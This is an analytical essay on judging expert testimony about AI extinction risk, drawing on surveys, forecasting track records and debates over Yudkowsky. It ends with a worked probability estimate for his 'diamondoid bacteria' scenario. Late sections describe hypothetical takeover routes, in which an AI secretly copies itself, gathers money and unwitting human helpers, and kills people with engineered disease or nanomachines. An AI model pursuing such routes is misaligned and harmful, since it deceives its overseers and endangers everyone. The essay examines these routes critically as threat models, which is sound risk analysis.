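Goldman distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". In the strong sense, experts have mostly true beliefs about the main questions in their field. In the weak sense, they know the evidence and what other specialists make of it, but may still be wrong about the main questions. Many people who study AI catastrophe are experts in the weak sense, but nobody can yet tell which of them are experts in the strong sense, because the main question has no known answer.

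It isn't clear which field the question belongs to. Machine-learning researchers know how developers train AI systems and what the systems can do. Safety researchers have studied how such systems might come to pursue the wrong goals. Superforecasters have practice estimating the probabilities of uncertain events. Most people in these groups aren't trained to predict how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous AI.

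Each group also has a weakness. Most machine-learning researchers are not specialists in long-term risk. A participant in the online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* points out that very few of the researchers surveyed had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. Many safety researchers chose their job because they were already worried. Superforecasters have done badly on AI in particular.

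Credentials do not settle whom to believe. Goldman observes that a degree or professional title shows that established people in the field were satisfied with the holder's knowledge and methods, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award for deep learning, which is strong evidence that all three understand the subject, but no comparable body certifies people who predict existential catastrophes.

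### What AI researchers say about extinction

The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a median probability of 10%, and an average of 18.3%, that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

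The median had been 5% in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions headlines that reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity and left out the part about losing power. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the 2023 survey, report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

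A median can also hide wide disagreement. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers in the newest survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He writes that non-experts can usually trust a consensus, but here there is none. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar split in a smaller survey, which asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an existential catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.

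AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its survey, and about 10% replied. Researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to reply because they were keener, or less likely because they were busier, and nobody knows which. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

A more serious problem is that the researchers' forecasts are inconsistent. Asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave the same chance by 2098. The definitions differ slightly, but surely not enough to explain a 56-year gap. Their probabilities of catastrophe may depend just as much on how the question is worded.

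The surveys are therefore good evidence that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence that the true probability is near 10%. An outsider who thought only cranks believed in the danger should stop thinking so. Although the worry is common, researchers do not agree on policy. In the same survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% said slower.

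One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some researchers may give a low figure because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low figures as a reason not to restrict it.

Readers can also easily confuse estimates of different outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI within five years, unless people introduce more safeguards. The term meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A disaster less costly than Hurricane Katrina could meet this definition, so the 10% figure is very weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

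### When agreement counts for less

Agreement among many experts is better evidence than one expert's opinion, but only if they would not all have made the same mistake. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru's opinion learns nothing when a thousand followers repeat it.

He shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, given that the first expert already believes the claim. The table shows this with invented numbers. A listener starts with a 10% belief in a claim. An expert then endorses it, which that expert would do 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, and the listener's belief rises to 18%. What a second endorsement adds depends on who gives it:

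| Second person | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted follower | 100% | 100% | 2 | 18% |
| Casual follower | 80% | 80% | 2 | 18% |
| Colleague who checks some of the reasoning | 80% | 60% | 2.7 | 23% |
| Independent expert | 60% | 30% | 4 | 31% |

The casual follower sometimes disagrees with the first expert, but the disagreement has nothing to do with whether the claim is true, so the casual follower's opinion adds no more evidence than the devoted follower's.

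In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for caution about the principle is that people can choose a guru well. If someone compared several thinkers and chose to follow the one whose predictions kept coming true, that choice is some evidence in the guru's favour, even if the follower now repeats everything the guru says.

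Many people who worry about AI risk learned the arguments from the same few writers, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and many sceptics repeat LeCun's arguments, so counting heads on either side exaggerates the evidence. The rise in the researchers' median estimate from 5% to 10% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Hundreds of people may have watched AI improve and separately become more worried, or they may have heard the same warnings from Hinton and Bengio.

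An outsider can ask how an expert came to hold a view. An expert who looked for flaws in the argument, and would have rejected it on finding one, provides more evidence than one who accepted it from a respected colleague. Someone who changed sides may be especially informative. Holden Karnofsky was publicly dismissive of AI risk, later came to take it seriously, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive.

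Collections of interviews need the same care. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at roughly 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at no less than 10%. But Palisade found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented, so the interviews show that some insiders are worried but not how common that worry is.

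### Interests on both sides

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports paid for by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since interests can also affect what people choose to study and how they read an ambiguous result.

AI companies want regulators to think their products are safe and investors to think their products will be enormously powerful. A warning about superintelligence makes it harder to reassure regulators but helps the pitch to investors. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus criticizes people who warn that AGI is near for giving the companies "essentially free publicity".

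Safety researchers depend on grants and jobs that exist because other people take the risk seriously. They may also enjoy believing they are helping to save the world. Sceptics who run AI companies, as LeCun does, would lose money if governments restricted AI. Academic sceptics have less money at stake, but anyone who has spent years telling audiences that the danger is science fiction would be embarrassed to change their mind. It is also more comfortable to believe that everything will be fine.

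Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Jacob Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing, because Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Statements like these could hurt the speaker's employer, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a press release, though sincere people can still be wrong.

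A speaker's motive for making a claim doesn't refute the claim. A locksmith who calls your lock weak has a motive to say so. If locksmiths say this about every lock, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave your belief unchanged. It gives you no reason to think the lock is strong, and you can still inspect the lock yourself. When a speaker has an interest in a conclusion, listeners should give less weight to the speaker's word but judge the arguments as they would judge anyone else's.

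### Records on AI progress

Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess now may later become easy for anyone to check. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy.

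Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

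AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and Todd reports that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had expected such progress, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

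Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also reports his own mistakes. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has a reason to highlight fast progress because he has argued since March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is more favorable to forecasters. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Good forecasts for 2025 evidently did not guarantee good ones for 2026, when FrontierMath scores more than doubled.

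The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored its 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

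When an event happens that one group gave a 24.6% chance and another 9.7%, it favours the first group's way of thinking by about 2.5 to 1. It would be wrong to multiply the ratios from all the tests together, because the tests all depended on how fast language models improved, and several bad forecasts with one shared cause are not much worse than one.

These results show that judging forecasters by their motives can be misleading. Company leaders had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, but their forecasts were closer to what happened than those of superforecasters, who had no product to sell.

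### Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, reviewed Yudkowsky's past predictions. He thought many people gave Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk extra weight because Yudkowsky had developed many of the arguments and had probably thought about them longer than anyone else. But Garfinkel pointed to a series of dramatic predictions that had failed or looked overconfident. In his late teens and early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to cause disaster within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

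Some readers replied that the nanotechnology prediction was like a silly school essay, which nobody should hold against an adult. Garfinkel disagreed, because few young people start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief, and because the prediction closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today.

Another critic argued that exploring a new subject naturally leads to a mixed record. Researchers without failed predictions have mostly avoided making bold ones, so judging people by their mistakes favours those who say little. On this view, outsiders should use Yudkowsky's record to decide which ideas deserve attention, not how probable each one is.

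Garfinkel answered that being original is different from being accurate, since the first person to take an idea seriously may have been overconfident before there was much evidence. He also thought the exact probability matters, because a 5% chance that everyone will die soon calls for different decisions from a 99% chance.

He later accepted several criticisms of his review. He had called his examples cherry-picked but had not explained that they were the first ones that came to mind. In hindsight, he would have either dropped his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defended it properly, and he might have removed one example. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

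Garfinkel's review is a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty simply because he holds it, but it does little to justify rejecting his arguments, which others have since examined and partly accepted. A fair comparison would require reviewing prominent sceptics' records in the same way, starting from a full list of their predictions.

### Why accuracy about AI is only partial evidence about catastrophe

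Someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about what follows. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks events have clearly vindicated the first, and that this makes it more puzzling how little economic growth and employment have changed. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected no large effects on either by now. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was largely right about the software but wrong about its effect on hospitals.

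A forecast of catastrophe needs further premises about whether developers can control advanced AI and how people will respond to early accidents. Faster progress makes Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build such systems, much more likely, but does much less to support his later ones. Likewise, the sceptics in the eight-week project already expected AI to surpass people at most economically important thinking by 2100, but doubted that this would lead to disaster. However, underestimating test scores does count against their view that there is plenty of time to prepare.

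No forecaster has a track record on existential catastrophes, and the fact that none has happened so far hardly favours either side. It is more useful to compare forecasters on earlier and smaller events, such as whether developers manage to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments.

### "You haven't read enough to disagree"

People who reject a claim about AI risk often hear that they should study the subject first. In 2006 the biologist PZ Myers called this kind of demand the *courtier's reply*. He was mocking people who said that Richard Dawkins should have studied theology before rejecting God. In Myers's parody, a courtier defends the naked emperor by complaining that critics have not read the scholarly works on the emperor's boots.

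You don't need to study the details of a theory if you have good reason to reject a premise they all depend on. For example, a person can reject astrology without learning to draw up a birth chart, because every chart relies on the premise that the planets' positions at birth shape people's lives. Similarly, someone with a good argument that AI systems will never plan towards goals doesn't need to study the many ways in which those goals could go wrong.

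It is fair to ask critics to read the literature when it already answers their objection. Someone who says that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI has missed an argument that takes a few minutes to read. Critics who draw stronger conclusions also need to know more. Anyone can say "I'm not convinced" without studying the subject, but they should know what the idea is before saying that all of it is certainly nonsense.

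A listener can find out which case they are in by asking which text answers their objection, and where. If the speaker names a chapter, the listener can read it in an evening. But a speaker who recommends several years of blog posts, without saying which one matters, could give the same reply to any critic, even one who is right. The speaker should also be able to say how much reading would be enough. If they say that anyone who still disagrees afterwards "hasn't really understood", the demand for more reading protects the claim from all criticism.

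People who are worried about AI cannot use this reply against every sceptic, because the sceptics in the eight-week project had studied the case for worry and could explain it. Sceptics have their own version, that only people who build AI systems are entitled to an opinion about them, but it does not exclude Hinton and Bengio, who have built such systems and are worried.

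## A worked case: the claim that AI could kill everyone with molecular machines

Yudkowsky has said that a superintelligence could kill everyone with tiny self-replicating machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria". In the most quoted version, from 2022, the machines run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world unnoticed and then strike everyone at the same moment. This sounds stranger than most claims about AI, but people have argued about it in detail for years, and laboratory results are relevant to part of it.

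A listener should begin by writing down their first reaction, ideally as a number. Suppose a newcomer writes 0.1%. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a review by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, mentions two other reactions. The critic Émile Torres called the idea "patently ridiculous" and took it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Joe Carlsmith listed the phrase among the things that made AI risk feel unreal to him, though he thought such things might still happen.

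Some of the strangeness comes from the name. Titotal found no scientific paper that used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", and traced its first appearance online to a 2021 post by Yudkowsky. Someone who looks it up and finds nothing will probably assume that he made the whole thing up. But scientists have studied a related idea called *diamondoid mechanosynthesis*, which means building solid objects by pushing molecules into place with a very fine tool. ("Diamondoids" are small, rigid cages of carbon and hydrogen atoms, arranged as in diamond.)

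### What Yudkowsky means

Yudkowsky calls his story a lower bound. He means that a superintelligence would have some method at least this effective, whether or not it used these particular machines, because it could think of anything he can and much more. The machines in the story are artificial devices, not bacteria in the biologist's sense. He thinks evolution left a lot of room for improvement, so a good designer could make microscopic machines much stronger than living cells.

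This reading is charitable, but it keeps the alarming part, which is that everyone dies without warning. It contains four claims:

1. Such machines are possible.
2. A superintelligence could design them with little or no experiment.
3. It could get the first ones made without anyone noticing.
4. Even without such machines, it would find some way to kill everyone.

The story about diamondoid machines fails if any of claims 1 to 3 is false, so their probabilities multiply. Claim 4 could be true even if the other three were false. All four are about what a superintelligence could do, not whether it would want to kill anyone.

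### Are such machines possible?

Living cells are tiny machines that copy themselves, so the dispute is about whether anyone could build much better ones from harder materials.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In 2001 Smalley wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world", as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts. He argued that a machine's fingers would be too fat to handle single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them.

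The two men then argued in a series of letters, which Chemical & Engineering News published with an introduction by Baum as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. They would hold reactive molecules in the right positions to react by ordinary chemistry, as enzymes do in a cell. Smalley asked whether the machines would contain real enzymes. If so, he argued, they would need water, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. If not, Drexler was relying on a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

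Drexler replied that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together.

Smalley's argument about fingers addressed a machine Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was much better, and Drexler answered it with calculations rather than experiments. In a 2004 letter, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Even if that is true, one failed proof that the machines are impossible does not show that they would work.

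Expert reviews did not settle the question. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a 2006 report by the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that they could not reliably predict what future machines could do. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle.

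Yudkowsky's machines also have to do more than Drexler's. Drexler told Smalley that his nanofactories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He was describing something like a desktop factory that people would supply with materials and power. His 1986 book did warn that replicating machines could threaten life on Earth, but even winning his whole argument with Smalley would not have shown that a machine can feed and copy itself outdoors. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that machines made of rare materials would run short of them, as algae and bacteria often run short of iron. Diamond is also not better than living material in every way, since a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of protein, according to *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*.

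One of titotal's readers tried to rule out the machines by calculating how much energy they would need, but the calculation contains two errors and does not rule them out. The reader estimated that the air contains 10^20 moles of carbon dioxide (a mole is a fixed, very large number of molecules), that turning one mole into diamond takes 390 kilojoules, and that the Earth receives 10^17 joules of sunlight per second. The reader concluded that converting even 1% of the atmosphere would take thousands of years, but these figures give only about 12 years for all the carbon dioxide. The first figure is also far too high. It is closer to the number of moles in the whole atmosphere, and carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of that. Correcting it reduces the time to a few days, although this assumes that the machines use all the sunlight, and real machines could capture only a small part of it.

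### What happened when people tried

In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build Drexler's kind of machine. Titotal reports that the group planned to complete the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, everything the group published was theory or computer simulation. In one simulation, a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five. A later paper reported success every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

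Only one team in the project did experiments. Its leader, the physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had publicly criticised these proposals in 2004 and then agreed to test them. After ten months on diamond, his team had only a few blurry images of the surface. The team then moved to silicon, which is easier to handle, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch there, but nobody in the project ever placed carbon atoms on diamond.

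Moriarty told titotal that we are "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers first moved single atoms across a surface in 1990, but 33 years later nobody had used such tools to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. Moriarty is a good witness by Goldman's criteria, since he has done the experiments and was willing to work on an idea he doubted. Titotal guessed that nanofactories would take at least another 60 years at the current rate, if they ever came. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, also judged the field to be at an early stage.

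This is good evidence that the machines are hard for people to build, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could build, as several of titotal's readers objected. Titotal had limited the analysis to the next decade or so and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself. One reader asked what could count as evidence against a superintelligence's abilities if the difficulties people have met do not. The critic who had raised the objection reasonably answered that a physical limit would count. For example, someone might show that the machines could not store enough energy for the reactions they need, though nobody in the discussion did so.

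### Could an AI design them without experiments?

Titotal doubts that intelligence can replace laboratory work. An AI can learn the board game Go by playing a hundred thousand games a minute, but a good simulation of a few molecules can take days or weeks on a supercomputer and is still only approximate. Real experiments are even slower, because people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed. One reader replied that a patient AI could wait for weeks. Another, who had run such simulations for a living, pointed out that an AI would have to test hundreds of candidates at every step, which would take years of supercomputer time.

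A reader sympathetic to the claim suggested imagining 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, who have a billion years to think but limited computing power and no way to run interesting experiments. The reader put their chances of designing the machines at 40%. That is only a guess, but even someone sympathetic to the claim thought they would be more likely to fail than succeed.

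AI has made more progress with proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. More than ten years ago, Yudkowsky was telling a version of his story in which the AI begins by working out how to predict the shapes of proteins, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of titotal's review. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely managed this in 2020, though critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could.

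Designing new proteins is a further step. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design protein shapes using only reasoning and code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target molecules. A specialised AI model then proposed the sequences of chemical building blocks, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates, about 11%, attached to their targets. More than half of the successes were for a single target, and another had only one.

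In a separate test, the model redesigned parts of working antibodies, and 70% of the new versions attached to their target, compared with 13% for three entirely new shapes. Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI responds that, for one new shape, GPT-6.2 proposed two very different sequences that both seemed to work.

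These results make claim 2 somewhat more likely. In 2023 titotal said AI had mainly helped by speeding up programming and paperwork, and three years later a general-purpose model was designing proteins that worked in the laboratory. But a soft protein that sticks to another molecule is very far from a machine that copies itself, and even further from one made of diamond.

The success rate also shows how much the designers still depend on experiments. If each design has an 11% chance of working, someone must test about 20 to have a 90% chance of finding one that does. That is easy in a laboratory, but an AI working without experiments would not know which design to keep. Even if each part had a 99% chance of working, and failures were independent, a hypothetical machine with 100 essential parts would have only a 37% chance of working on the first attempt. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability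 to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics to the same dependence on laboratory work.

### Could it have them made unnoticed?

Claim 3 has received the least attention. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI gets people to make the first parts without telling them what the parts are for. Titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping any attempt to build such machines, "if we bother to look". The review gives little argument for this beyond the size of the task.

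The answer depends heavily on claim 2. If the AI's first design works, only a few people need to help it, and none of them has to understand the project. If the AI needs thousands of experiments, it must use laboratories for years, and someone is much more likely to ask what the work is for. An AI that already runs automated laboratories with its owners' permission would have less to hide, but titotal notes that building such laboratories would be an enormous job.

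### Does the conclusion need the example?

Many of Yudkowsky's defenders say that none of this matters much, because the machines are only an illustration. The written record mostly supports them, though their defence could look like a retreat to a weaker claim. In the version from more than ten years ago, he already called the story "the concrete illustration I often use". But in 2022 he also wrote that published analyses of nanotechnology were enough to make his point. So he was using the example as evidence as well as illustration, and anyone it persuaded has a reason to reconsider.

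One of titotal's readers compared the situation to a woman who warns that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. An engineer shows that the boilers are fine, and she answers that the ship will still sink because it will hit a sandbar. She could be right, but her listeners should believe her a little less than before. Another reader objected that her real theory was sabotage, and that an exploding boiler was just one thing a saboteur might arrange, so ruling it out should hardly change anyone's mind. The first side answered that if ten examples of sabotage all proved impossible, everyone would start to doubt the saboteur's powers, so ruling out even one should raise some doubt.

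How much this should lower someone's confidence in claim 4 depends on how much they relied on the example. Say a person gives claim 4 a 60% chance, and thinks that if it is true, there is a 50% chance that the diamondoid machines would work. If they then learn for certain that the machines would not work, their probability for claim 4 should fall to 43%. If they had given the machines only a 10% chance, it should fall to 57%. Titotal's review gave reasons to think the machines were less likely to work but did not rule them out, so the drop should be smaller in both cases.

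Another reader argued that easy nanotechnology is central to the idea that everyone dies *with no warning*. An AI needs electricity, computer chips and repairs. If it can't quickly build tiny factories to supply them, it has to keep human industry running until robots can replace it. That would take time, and people might notice. Dropping the assumption of easy nanotechnology therefore weakens the forecast of a sudden, unnoticed end more than the forecast of a catastrophe.

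### What supports the general claim?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares rely much less on any particular weapon. They argue that the outcome can be easier to predict than the route. We know an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go, and a beginner can be sure of losing to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will play. They also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have foreseen what Spanish guns would do. The book tells one detailed story of extinction as an illustration, in which the AI starts by secretly copying itself, acquiring money and human helpers, and using an engineered disease.

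The chess comparison is persuasive only if the two sides start roughly equal. A grandmaster with only a king will lose to a beginner with a full set of pieces. People start with all the factories, power stations and armies, and a new superintelligence might start with none of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could get them by persuading, paying or deceiving people, so the argument depends on how easy that would be.

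Companies and governments might also let AI run factories, laboratories and weapons because it does the work better, and then it would not need a secret invention to kill everyone. The reader who imagined the 10,000 scientists considers the debate about molecular machines mostly unimportant, because they expect weaker AI systems to make humans obsolete before anyone builds one powerful enough to invent them. This route sounds much less absurd than diamondoid bacteria, but it takes longer, and people would have many chances to stop.

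Some defenders propose a different weapon. One of titotal's readers wrote that engineered bacteria would be enough, but refused to explain how because the details would be dangerous. Another joked that he knew how to stop any engineered bacteria and couldn't say how either. Keeping such details secret is sensible, but an argument should not persuade anyone who has not heard it. A third reader suggested letting a sceptical expert whom both sides trust examine such an argument in private, which would at least give outsiders the expert's report to consider.

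### A judgement on each part

The percentages for claims 1 to 3 below are rough guesses. Each assumes that a superintelligence exists and is trying to kill everyone, and that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Judgement | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The machines are possible | 40% | No known law forbids them, but nobody has built even a simple version | A laboratory assembles a working three-dimensional device this way, or physicists find a limit that rules the machines out |
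| 2. An AI could design them with little experiment | 30% | AI is improving quickly at protein design, but most new designs still fail | AI-designed machines with many parts work, or keep failing, on the first attempt |
| 3. It could have them made unnoticed | 40% | A few helpers might suspect nothing, but a long project would be hard to hide | Independent tests show how often laboratories and suppliers notice suspicious requests |
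| 4. It would find some way to kill everyone | Likely if people have given AI control of much of the economy, and very uncertain if it is new and closely watched | Greater intelligence helps, but so does holding the factories and weapons | AI systems gain, or fail to gain, money and control while people are trying to prevent it |

Multiplying the probabilities of claims 1 to 3 gives about 5%. This is a rough estimate, since halving each guess would give less than 1% and doubling each would give nearly 40%. It is about fifty times the newcomer's initial 0.1%, so calling the claim "patently ridiculous" was too strong. But 5% is also far too low for something that Yudkowsky presented as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

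Further argument about diamond would do little to settle claim 4. Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* lists how easy it is to improve on bacteria among the field's deep disagreements, and also mentions how the economy will respond to weak AI systems. The second question matters more here because it affects how much an AI would already control by the time it could turn on people.
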